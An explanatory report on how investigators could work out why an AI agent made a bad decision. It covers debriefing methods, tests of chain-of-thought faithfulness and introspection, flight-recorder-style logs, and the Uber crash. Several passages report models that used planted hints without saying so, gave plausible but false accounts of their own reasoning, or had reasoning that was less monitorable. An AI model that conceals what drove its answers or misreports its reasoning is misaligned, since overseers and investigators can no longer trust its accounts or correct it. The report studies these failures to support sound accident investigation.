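Khanna and colleagues imagine a test pilot, Pat, who must decide when a human should override the AI. Suppose the AI made good decisions on 980 of 1,000 test landings, an accuracy of 98%. If 12 of the 20 bad decisions came from the 40 landings in gusty crosswinds, the AI was wrong 30% of the time in those winds and less than 1% of the time otherwise. Pat would have no reason to take over in a crosswind based on the overall accuracy alone.

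A breakdown by weather would help, but only for conditions that the testers recorded separately. Pat's next landing may combine conditions that never occurred together in the tests. There may also be no agreed correct answer to count errors against, because several responses to the same situation could turn out well, and Pat may know things about the aircraft and circumstances that the testers didn't.

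For this reason, Khanna and colleagues have the assessor judge whether a decision is a failure. A failure counts as one even if the agent later recovers from it. To localise the fault behind a failure, the assessor finds the part of the explanation where the erroneous reasoning appears.

Knowing the fault behind a failure can help Pat judge where else the agent might fail. If the agent continued its landing because it overestimates braking on wet runways, Pat should probably override it on icy ones too. If it continued because a late flight raised its score, the danger extends to dry runways and other decisions. Pat may also find a fault before it causes a failure. Localising a fault does not repair it, however. Khanna and colleagues compare this to medicine, where doctors must identify a disease before they can cure it but may still lack an effective treatment.

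### A review in Tug of War

The researchers tested AAR/AI with Tug of War, their custom StarCraft II game. Two AI players fight in two lanes, and each player has a base at its end of each lane. Every round, a player receives money to spend on buildings in one of the lanes, on raising its future income, or on both. Each building produces one fighting unit per round, and each of the three unit types is effective against one of the others. The players can't steer their units, which march towards the enemy base and attack whatever is in the way. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

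Reviews in the 2022 experiment began with a 30-to-40-minute tutorial. The researcher explained the game and the display, and told the assessors that the agent they were studying would lose. The replay paused at round 8, and the assessors wrote down which lane they thought the agent would build in and what it would buy. After watching the next round, they described what the agent had done, suggested why, and said what it should have done differently.

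The assessor then saw the search tree, which extended two rounds ahead. It showed five of the 20 actions the agent had examined: the two the agent rated best, one from the middle and the two it rated worst.

In one branch, the agent predicted that the enemy's bottom base would be badly damaged after one round but would have recovered in the next predicted state. Bases cannot heal in Tug of War, so anyone who knows the rules can see that the prediction is impossible, even without knowing that a neural network produced it. One participant labeled a report "Nexus health" (a nexus is a base) and wrote that the health bar was "low in the first state and then becomes full".

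The agent chooses its actions by comparing predicted futures, so if it predicts that damage to a base will disappear, it may not attack a base that it could destroy. Pilots could find a similar fault in a landing agent that predicted the aircraft would have more fuel in ten minutes than it had now.

Finding some faults didn't require much knowledge of the rules, because the agent's predictions contradicted each other. In one branch, it predicted that its own base would be destroyed but that it would win. In another, buying two marines (the cheapest unit) instead of one cut its predicted chance of winning from over 99% to 0.1%.

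The assessor also had to say why each problem occurred, which is much harder without AI training. One participant spotted an error in the agent's prediction of enemy troops but wrote, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction." An engineer would still have to find out what in the training caused the error, but would know which prediction to examine.

### The first two studies

The Oregon State team first tried AAR/AI in two small studies of students who were familiar with strategy games but had not taken AI courses. In the first, 11 students each worked with a researcher for up to two hours. They reviewed every third round of a game, thinking aloud and using search trees printed on paper. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. Only one said the process didn't help, because they believed their experience with strategy games already let them understand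 the agent.

The researchers used Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that teachers use to classify learning, to judge how well the students understood the agent. Every student reached the fifth level at least once by evaluating one of the agent's decisions and justifying the verdict. But a student can justify a wrong verdict, and Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the study reveals little about how accurate the students' mental models were.

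Some of those models were clearly wrong. Several students became sure the agent was following a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead and its explanation showed no such plan. Crash investigators could easily make the same mistake, because they are used to asking what a pilot intended. A facilitator could reduce the risk by explaining at the start how far ahead the agent looks.

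In the second study, the team compared explanations with and without the search tree by having students review seven decisions on a computer. Both groups assessed identical play, because the team used the same agent for both and hid its predictions from one group.

The problems reported by the group without the predictions were all disagreements with the agent's strategy, such as "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?" Some students with the full tree raised similar objections, but others showed that a particular prediction was false. One compared a prediction with the next state of the game and wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." Without the predictions, people could identify what they regarded as failures but had little chance of finding the faults that caused them.

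Students in both studies wanted to know where the tree's percentages came from, but the tree couldn't show this because a neural network had produced them. Some wanted to see the worst action available or all the actions that would have spent the agent's money. In the second study, 10 of the 21 students with usable screen recordings never changed what the display showed, apart from moving around it and zooming in, so the designers' choice of what to show first determined what nearly half of them saw. Somebody would have to make the same choice in a crash investigation, and an important branch could remain hidden.

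### The 2022 experiment

Neither study compared people who used AAR/AI with people who didn't. To make that comparison, Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had taken no AI classes. About two-thirds were students, and the median age was 24. They tossed a coin to assign each person to AAR/AI (33 people) or a comparison group (32 people), and held the sessions by video call.

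Both groups saw the same game and explanations. Participants predicted the agent's next move, watched it, and then marked problems in the search tree. The comparison group only had to describe what the agent had done and any problems they found. The AAR/AI group also had to explain why the agent had acted as it did, say what they would change, and answer the same set of questions about each problem. They could label each problem, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

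The explanations contained ten known faults, five in each of two decisions. Half were impossible or inconsistent predictions of the next state, and half were wrong estimates of who would win. Participants earned one point for marking the location of a fault and up to one more for describing it. They could therefore earn 20 points, and got no extra credit for reporting the same fault twice. The researchers calculated two scores for each person:

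recall = points earned ÷ 20

precision = points earned ÷ (2 × number of problems reported)

Recall measures how many of the AI's faults a person found, and precision measures how many of their reports were correct. Someone who earned 5 points with 13 reports would have a recall of 25% and a precision of about 19%, close to the averages for the AAR/AI group.

| Average per person | AAR/AI | Comparison group |
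|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The difference in recall was large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .0001). The difference in precision was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = .046), but it is still useful evidence because people who reported everything that looked odd would be expected to gain recall but lose precision. More people found each of the ten faults with AAR/AI than without it, and the comparison group missed one fault entirely.

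Khanna and colleagues also report that people using AAR/AI were, on average, almost six times as likely to find a given fault. This figure is an odds ratio, which can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 10% of a group find a fault, the odds of finding it are 1 to 9. Odds six times as high are 6 to 9, which means 40% find it, or four times as many people. The advantage seems smaller in the recall figures, where the AAR/AI group earned about three times as many points as the comparison group.

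Even with AAR/AI, participants earned less than a quarter of the available points. The researchers think the two-hour sessions were too short for the task. The low precision is harder to interpret because a report that matched none of the ten faults counted against a participant even if it described a real weakness in the agent's strategy. The researchers had also told participants to report anything they considered a problem.

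It is also unclear which part of AAR/AI helped. The AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on both decisions, so they may have found more partly because they looked for longer. Going through the tree row by row may also have kept them from missing parts of it. The comparison group had no method for searching the tree, so the results show that AAR/AI is better than an unstructured search, but not that it is better than a simpler method such as a short checklist. Because both groups predicted the agent's move first, the experiment did not test whether stating an expectation helps.

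Khanna and colleagues suspect that labelling helped. Participants who used labels about the game, the AI's reasoning or arithmetic tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.5. Many of these reports read like an audit. In one, a participant complained that "the total marines are 9 but it only shows 6". But people who understand a problem well are also more likely to give it a meaningful label, so labelling may be a sign of success rather than a cause.

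### Finding the decision that went wrong

The researchers deliberately chose decisions that contained faults for the 2022 experiment. Crash investigators would have to find such decisions themselves, possibly among thousands. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, presents a visual tool for this problem. The tool guides the user through a whole game, then individual decisions, then the explanation of each decision, with AAR/AI questions at every level.

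In an invented example of such a debriefing, Jane, who knows StarCraft II, wants to find out why an agent lost. A timeline shows that the agent's bottom base began to lose health rapidly at round 13, and that the enemy had started building up its forces there around round 11. Jane looks at round 11 and finds that the enemy bought nine marines, although the agent had predicted a single unit of another type. She expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane, but it builds in the top one.

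Jane then opens the search tree and sees that the agent gave most of its options a 98% or 99% chance of winning, including many in the bottom lane. She concludes that the agent had detected the threat but underestimated its urgency, and recommends more training on similar situations. Like a crash investigator, she works back from the visible damage to the decision that preceded it.

However, Jane's conclusion is only a hypothesis. She could test it by changing the agent's move and replaying the game to see whether it still lost. Tabatabai and colleagues based the example on what they found in their own trained agent, but an example written by a tool's designers can't show whether other people would find the same fault. The tool also covers only one game at a time. Investigators would want to compare many flights, because a pattern across several would be better evidence of a fault than one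 odd decision.

In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2024), Gu, Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory propose a debriefing in which people put questions to a large language model. Their tool replays a session of the building game Minecraft in which a human and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. The user watches synchronised videos from both players' points of view, on a timeline that marks the agent's decisions. They can pause the replay and type a question, which GPT-4 answers.

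GPT-4 receives a written description of the agent and the task, a log of events, and the time at which the user paused the video, but it doesn't see the video itself. If the agent keeps chopping wood when the human already has enough for the whole house, the user can ask which phase of its plan the agent was in. One of the agents follows a readable decision tree, and the log records the phase and branch it used at each point, so the user can check GPT-4's answer.

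This would let investigators ask follow-up questions in their own words, which a fixed form does not allow. But Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate. If the log omits the reason for an action, the model may supply a plausible one. The tool also doesn't require people to write down an expectation first, as AAR/AI does, so they may go straight to the answer.

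Gu and colleagues outline an experiment to test the tool but give no results. Each participant would build three houses with the agent, and only some would use the tool after each house. The researchers could introduce random errors into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and see whether participants can tell what went wrong. These three categories of error come from military debriefings and would also suit a crash. The landing agent might have failed to detect the water, detected it and continued anyway, or correctly ordered full braking that the aircraft did not deliver. A search tree would be most useful in the second case, and investigators would need sensor and aircraft data to recognise the others.

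Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, develops a related way to test assessment methods. He alters agents to produce "mutants" of different quality and asks people to rank them. If people can't detect a change he made, the explanation or the process is not good enough. An investigation agency could prepare for a real case by planting faults in copies of a flight agent and checking how many its investigators find.

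### Using the method after a real accident

Real faults may be much harder to see than those in the 2022 experiment. All ten occurred naturally in the agent, but people in trial sessions rarely found the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine. They also cut the search tree to a part that contained the faults. Crash investigators will not have these aids. Some of the most dangerous faults may also break no rule that an expert could use to spot them. A prediction that fuel will increase in flight is obviously wrong, but a prediction that the aircraft will stop with 300 metres of runway left looks reasonable. Investigators would have to compare it with the recorded landing or with tests on similar runways.

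Tug of War also divides play into clear decisions, one every 30 seconds. An AI flying an aircraft may adjust the controls many times a second, and no pilot could review each adjustment. Investigators would have to group these adjustments into choices that make sense to a pilot, such as whether to continue an approach. This is straightforward if the AI calculates a score for each choice. If it only converts sensor readings into control movements, the decision to continue may exist only in the investigators' description. They could still complete steps 3 and 4, but for step 5 they would need to use a post-hoc explanation or rerun the AI with different inputs.

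The debriefing also needs a facilitator. In the studies, the researchers had built the agent, knew its faults and could explain the display. After a crash, an independent AI specialist would be a safer choice than the developer, if given enough access to learn how the system worked. The facilitator should avoid steering the assessors. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers refused to tell participants whether a suspected problem was real.

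Professional investigators might do considerably better than the participants, since a career in aviation provides far more experience than ten hours of strategy games, and an investigation lasts months. In the first study, the two students who criticised the agent's decisions most strongly were experienced players. But the only student who dismissed the process also cited experience, and professionals might be reluctant to answer the same questions dozens of times, which some participants already found repetitive. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting assessors choose where to pause, which would reduce the tedium but could let them skip a decision that seemed unimportant.

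Dodge and colleagues leave open whether AAR/AI is rigorous enough for catastrophic failures that take investigators many hours to examine. One way to make it more thorough would be to return to using a team, as the Army does. If five assessors each had an independent one-in-four chance of finding a fault, at least one of them would find it about 76% of the time. The figure would probably be lower in practice, because assessors with similar training tend to miss the same things. The team would also produce dozens of reports that didn't identify a real fault, and would need access to the AI to test which reports were right.

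A language-model agent would fit some of the steps better than others. Investigators could state what it should have done, then read the log of its messages and commands to see what it did. The agent may not have a search tree, but it can write fluent reasons for its actions, and investigators may be tempted to use these at step 5. The prediction of a healing base was useful evidence because the agent had used it to choose its move. A written reason would be equally useful only if it had influenced the action. Investigators could test this by rerunning the agent without the circumstance it cites.

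## Can investigators simply ask the AI why it acted?

Suppose a language model had advised the crew in the hypothetical landing on a wet runway. Investigators could type "Why did you recommend landing?" and get a reply within seconds, in a pilot's vocabulary. This is the form of explanation closest to an interview, but the reply may have little to do with what produced the recommendation.

A text's value as evidence depends on when it was written and which system wrote it. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model builds its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so reasoning written before the recommendation can influence it. A reply to the investigators is a new calculation made after the recommendation, so it cannot have influenced it. If investigators load a fresh copy of the model with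 the flight's logs, that copy has no more information about the flight than any other reader of the logs.

A description may also come from a second model that had no part in the decision, such as GPT-4 in the Minecraft debriefing tool. Some AI companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, written by another model, so investigators should ask whether they have the original text. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also built decoders that read the deciding model's internal activity.

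### How well people know their own reasons

People's explanations of their own choices are an imperfect standard for judging an AI's. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their choices. When asked for their reasons, people work out what would plausibly have caused such a choice and report that.

One of their examples is an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum until they could catch it. Maier then asked how they had got the idea. "It just dawned on me" was a typical answer, and a psychology professor described picturing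 monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Maier gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

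In another study, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Both groups apparently relied on the same general idea of what moves readers, and reading the description gave students no better insight into its effect.

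Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can report their reasons correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. They also admit they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarised views on introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended what people say while working on a problem, but had less confidence in explanations given afterwards. If that distinction carries over to language models, a chain of thought deserves more weight than an explanation the model gives later.

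*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the legacy of the 1977 article mixed, because many researchers cited it but none had built a research programme on it. In the team's own method, people chose the more attractive of two faces and were sometimes given the other photograph by sleight of hand. Many didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and genuine ones. An investigator who heard only the explanations would have struggled to tell which were genuine.

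### What pilots remember after an emergency

Flight recorders sometimes let investigators check a crew's memory in detail. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust in one of its four engines at about 41,000 feet, rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. The crew said the instruments showing the aircraft's attitude had failed, and the flight engineer said the other three engines had also lost thrust. The NTSB concluded that those engines had kept running, and that the crew had most likely become disoriented and disbelieved working instruments.

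The flight engineer also remembered turning on the standby ignition as soon as the engines seemed to fail, which would have been above 30,000 feet. Turning it on cut power to some of the flight recorder's channels, and the resulting gaps in the data show that he did so much later, at roughly 14,500 feet.

Sullenberger's memory of the Hudson landing was also wrong on one point. He believed he had kept to the recommended gliding speed until he configured the aircraft for landing, then stayed safely above the minimum speed. According to the NTSB's report, the aircraft was below the gliding speed for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below the minimum for the last 200 feet. The NTSB attributed his difficulty maintaining speed partly to stress and workload. The low-speed warning also did not sound, because warnings about the ground took priority.

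Sullenberger said he had not extended the flaps further because that would have added drag, and he wanted enough energy to raise the nose before touching the water. No recorder could confirm that he had thought this at the time, so the NTSB considered whether the decision was reasonable and consistent with the available guidance. It was, but an explanation can sound reasonable and still be mistaken, as many did in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. This hardly mattered for the Hudson landing, because the decision was sound whatever had prompted it, but investigators of a bad decision need to know what actually caused it.

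Investigators learn to expect such errors. Godley and Walker (2023), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a training presentation from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, warn that stress narrows attention, that memories of an event change every time people talk about it, and that a stranger's confidence is almost meaningless as a guide to accuracy. After an Airbus crashed in New York in November 2001, 56% of 354 eyewitnesses reported a fire and 22% said there was none. *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training* describes a simulated high-stress traffic stop after which police officers' memory of their route differed significantly from the route they had taken.

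Stress will not distort an AI's account, and investigators can question a copy that no earlier interview has affected. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of plausible explanations of why people do things, so they can easily produce the kind of answer that Maier got.

### Testing a chain of thought

The usual test of whether a chain of thought is faithful closely resembles Maier's experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, researchers then keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. They use another language model for this check, because a keyword search can be misleading.

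A model that switched its answer on 200 questions and mentioned the hint in 50 of those cases would have acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported an average of 25% for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. Maier's participants acknowledged their hint at a similar rate.

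*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also checked whether the acknowledgement reached the answer a user sees. It covered 12 reasoning models with public weights and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its visible answer | 32.3% |
| In its visible answer only | 0.5% |
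| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the visible answer did so in only about 33%. Investigators who had only the messages shown to the crew could therefore miss most of what the reasoning would reveal. The results also varied a great deal between models and types of hint, so a good average is weak evidence about the particular model on board.

The studies used different models and hints, so they don't show that reasoning texts became far more honest between 2025 and 2026. A reasoning text can also mention a hint without stating that it decided the answer. In these tests, researchers planted a short, identifiable piece of text that the reasoning could mention. There is no such text when a model tends to favour landing because of something in its training.

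According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning, for example by causing one glaringly illogical step or by biasing the reasoning slightly at many points. To find out which happened, researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and count the answers. Suppose investigators did this with the landing recommendation. If the share of continuations that favoured landing jumped from 40% to 90% after the sentence "The water will have drained by then", they would have a specific claim to check against the weather records. If the share instead rose by a few points with every sentence, no single statement would account for the recommendation. Investigators could then remove the delay from the input and repeat the test to see whether the gradual rise disappeared.

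*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the landing example, the delay might have led the model to focus on reasons to land, and those reasons might then have produced the recommendation just as the model described. The account would be true but incomplete. The missing part could be the most important one for an investigator, because the remedy may be to stop telling the model that the flight is late.

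### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

An AI's explanation after the event is worth more than an outsider's reading of the logs only if the model has some access to its own workings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do not accept a model's description of the process behind its "creative" writing as introspection. They do accept, as a minimal example, a case where a model correctly inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

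*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Lindsey, sets stricter conditions. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and changing the state must change the description. The model must not infer the description from its own earlier output, and it must register the state internally before describing it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four conditions. The model in Comșa and Shanahan's example would fail them if it worked out its temperature by noticing how odd its own sentences were.

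Lindsey tested models using "concept injection". Researchers find the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, add it to the model's activity during an unrelated task, and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. They know the right answer because they planted the pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests that it had information its past behaviour did not reveal, but the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's verdicts matched its own internal probabilities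 no better than they matched those of other models.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt some of the positive results. In one type of test, a model has to predict labels derived from its own internal activity. They found that simple classifiers given only the input did equally well, so the models could have made their predictions without introspection. In another, a model has to detect tampering with its internal activity. The models could not reliably distinguish such tampering from manipulation of the input, so they may only have noticed that something was odd.

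*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* changed a model's internal activity while keeping the visible text the same, and identified internal components that influenced whether the model reported the change and where it said the change was. This is evidence of a causal link between the model's internal state and its report. But noticing a planted change is much easier than explaining a recommendation to land, which may depend on dozens of things at once.

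Researchers at Anthropic found that a model gave a plausible but false account of a far simpler task. They examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the correct answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

### Should investigators use the account at all?

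Reading a chain of thought is worthwhile because it often contains what investigators need, in words they can understand without a specialist. If an agent wrote before landing that a 12-knot tailwind was within limits when the limit was 10, investigators would find a serious error in minutes. On long problems, a model may also be unable to reach its answer without writing down intermediate steps, which makes those steps more likely to have affected the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 11.8% of the influenced answers came with no acknowledgement of the influence anywhere, but the other 88% acknowledged it somewhere, and that rate of disclosure would be very useful to investigators.

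The argument against relying on the AI's account is that investigators may find it convincing even when it doesn't reflect why the AI acted. Domain experts judge an explanation by whether it makes professional sense, and language models are very good at producing explanations that do. In Ehsan and colleagues' study, participants tended to prefer the robot whose reasons came from a translation model, although those reasons played no part in how it moved. Investigators also can't recognise an omission the way researchers who plant a hint can, because they don't know what a faithful account should contain. The difficulty may be growing, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its flagship model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning that its reasoning is a poorer guide to what it is doing.

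The first argument is convincing while investigators are still looking for possible causes, and the second is convincing once they start writing their findings. Investigators have good reason to test the delay if the reasoning mentions it, but they can't rule it out just because the reasoning doesn't. A pilot on the team who suspects the delay should be allowed to test it even then.

### Checks that a domain expert can make

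Investigators can test a stated reason by rerunning the case without it. A specialist may have to operate the model, but an aviation expert is the right person to decide what to change. Suppose the adviser's explanation was that the runway was long enough. The team could shorten the runway in the input until it was clearly too short, and separately remove the delay. Because language models choose their words partly at random, each version needs many runs. The results might look like this:

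| Change to the input | Runs that recommended landing |
|---|---|
| None | 84 of 100 |
| Runway too short | 81 of 100 |
| Flight on time | 35 of 100 |

A drop from 84 to 81 could easily be chance, so the stated reason had little or no effect. The delay, which the explanation left out, had a large effect. If the delay and low fuel had each been enough to produce the recommendation, removing only one would change almost nothing, and investigators might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. To avoid this mistake, they should also test removing suspected causes together.

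The next check comes from witness interviews. Godley and Walker recommend starting with open questions such as "What happened?" and using leading questions only as a last resort, because these suggest an answer. Investigators can ask separate fresh copies of an AI opposite leading questions. For example, they could ask one copy why the delay mattered and another why it didn't. If both give confident explanations, neither explanation is good evidence. Consistent answers are not proof either, since almost all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them.

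The psychology experiments suggest two variations, which would need trials before an investigation relied on them. Investigators could give a copy a false log in which it had recommended going around, and ask it why, as Johansson and colleagues did with the swapped photographs. If the copy defends that decision just as fluently, investigators should give little weight to its defence of the real one. They could also give the genuine log to an unrelated model and ask it to explain the decision. If the two models give the same explanation, the original model's account probably contains no inside knowledge, just as students who had read the description of the crib knew no more about its effect than those who hadn't.

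Investigators can compare specific claims with the logs. If an adviser writes that it had considered the latest report on braking conditions, but the log shows that the report arrived 20 seconds after the recommendation, the claim is false, like the flight engineer's memory of the ignition switch. A claim that matches the log proves less, particularly if the copy had read the log before answering. Godley and Walker find that asking a witness to go through an event again always produces more information. A language model will also produce more text when asked again, but investigators should check each new detail.

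Investigators can also ask the model what would have changed its recommendation, and then test the answer. If the model replies that it would never have recommended landing after a report of poor braking, they can add such a report to the input and run the case a hundred times.

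## What records does an investigator need after an accident involving AI?

Investigators can do reruns only if someone decided before the accident to keep the right records. The table lists the records they would need after the hypothetical wet-runway landing, in which an AI agent continued its approach instead of going around.

| Record | Question that investigators cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
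| Sensor inputs, as the model received them | Did any information about the water reach the agent? |
| Exact model version, including its weights | Is the copy in the laboratory the system that flew the aircraft? |
| Outputs, with confidence figures | How far did the agent expect the aircraft to roll, and how sure was it? |
| Alternatives considered, with their scores | Did the agent evaluate going around, and was the choice close? |
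| Human commands, and what the crew saw and heard | Did the crew know enough to intervene, and did they try? |
| Time stamps from synchronised clocks | Did the report of poor braking arrive before or after the decision? |
| Internal state and settings | Would the agent do the same again from the same starting point? |

Investigators can sometimes rebuild a missing record from the others. With the inputs, the model and its internal state, they can recompute the outputs and the scores of the alternatives. But they can't work backwards from the outputs to the inputs, or calculate which buttons the crew pressed. If storage is limited, the recorder should therefore save the inputs, the internal state and the human commands first. Recorded outputs are still useful for checking the rerun. If the recorder shows that continuing scored 12 points and the rerun gives it 4, something is missing from the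 rerun.

Investigators need a record of the system's internal state, which is easy to overlook. It includes whatever the system carries over from one moment to the next, such as the earlier positions of a moving object. If investigators rerun the system from one second before the crash without that information, the model may behave differently than it did in the accident, even though every sensor reading is correct.

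### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They call it an "ethical black box" and think it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine a grandmother who collapses at home. Her care robot should have called for help, but paramedics find it wandering aimlessly. To learn what went wrong, the family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out.

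*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), sets out a draft standard for the recorder. The recorder stores time-stamped data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision-making, ideally with the reasons for each decision. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each operational record includes the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, in case the two disagree.

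Nearly all the operational fields in the draft are optional, including the sensor readings, the camera images and the field for a decision and its reason. The robot's version number is optional too. A manufacturer could comply with a log that showed when the robot was running and almost nothing about what it did. Winfield and colleagues published this first draft for comment, and a version for trained models would need to make several of these fields compulsory.

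The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when its memory is full. If it has room for 3,600 records and writes one per second, it keeps only the last hour. The grandmother's robot was still moving when the paramedics arrived, so if she had been on the floor for two hours, the recorder would have overwritten the record of her fall. If a machine can keep running after an accident, its recorder needs some way to save the records from around the time of the accident.

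*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder store the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that reasons about the ethics of its actions. The paper argues that an investigator could then find out exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision. That is plausible if the governor reasons in explicit steps. If a neural network made the decision, investigators would still need the explanation methods described earlier to interpret the network's internal states.

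### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

Winfield's team has staged a series of accidents to test both the recorder and the investigation process. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one that volunteers acted out in February 2024. "Paul", a warehouse worker, wore a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps the arms to lift. He scuffled with his co-worker "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then resumed work without a supervisor, and a box fell on his face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding to his movements. His manager thought Paul was upset and had probably made a wrong movement.

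The two investigators were also volunteers, led by Carl Macrae, a professor who studies accident investigation. They arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, then interviewed six people, including Paul, Mike, the paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer. Finally, they examined the log, which was designed to record 12 values per second. Six covered the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles and the resulting commands to the motors, and the other six covered the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of an unplanned fault, the recorder captured no muscle readings that day.

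The investigators were highly confident in their explanation of Paul's accident. All the values in the log had gone to zero when he fell, which indicated that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had cut the power as part of the scenario. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, so Paul might not have pushed Mike, but without the muscle readings they couldn't be confident. The sampling rate is another reason for caution, since a shove can take less than a second.

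Winfield and colleagues report that all-zero records could mean that the recorder itself had failed, although they also call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry that confirms only that the robot is switched on and working.

Neither investigator was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the log hard to interpret. They wanted graphs of trends over time, or an animated playback. They also thought they could have asked the witnesses better questions if they had read the log first. But they saw a risk in starting with it, because a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened. Investigators could instead take an open-ended account from each witness, read the log, and then go back with specific questions.

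The organisers knew the true cause, so they could check the investigators' answer, which they couldn't do after a real accident. But this was one case with two investigators, and the main fault was a loss of power, so it did not test whether such a log can explain a bad decision.

### The last six seconds before the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's final report includes a timeline of how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

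| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
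| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. The software predicted an object's path partly from its label and partly from its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" was stationary unless a new label indicated otherwise. So the software repeatedly lost its record of the woman's movement as she walked towards the car's lane.

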